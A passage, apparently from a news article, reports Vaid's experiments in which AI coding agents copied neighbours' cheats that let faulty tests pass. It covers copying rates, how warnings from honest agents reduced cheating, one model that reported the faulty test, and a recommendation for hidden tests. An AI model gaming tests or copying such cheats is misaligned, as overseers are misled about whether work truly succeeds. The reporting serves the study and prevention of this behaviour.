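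Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheat in each network. The cheat had no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. But in a separate team experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

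Scientists face a similar temptation when a journal accepts only striking results and they can see which methods got their colleagues published. The experiments exaggerate this temptation because no honest solution could pass the test. Not all models copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

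A company can correct such a fault faster than a university, because it can change the rules or replace every agent in a day. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Programmers can run such tests in minutes, but researchers cannot check a claim about patients that quickly.
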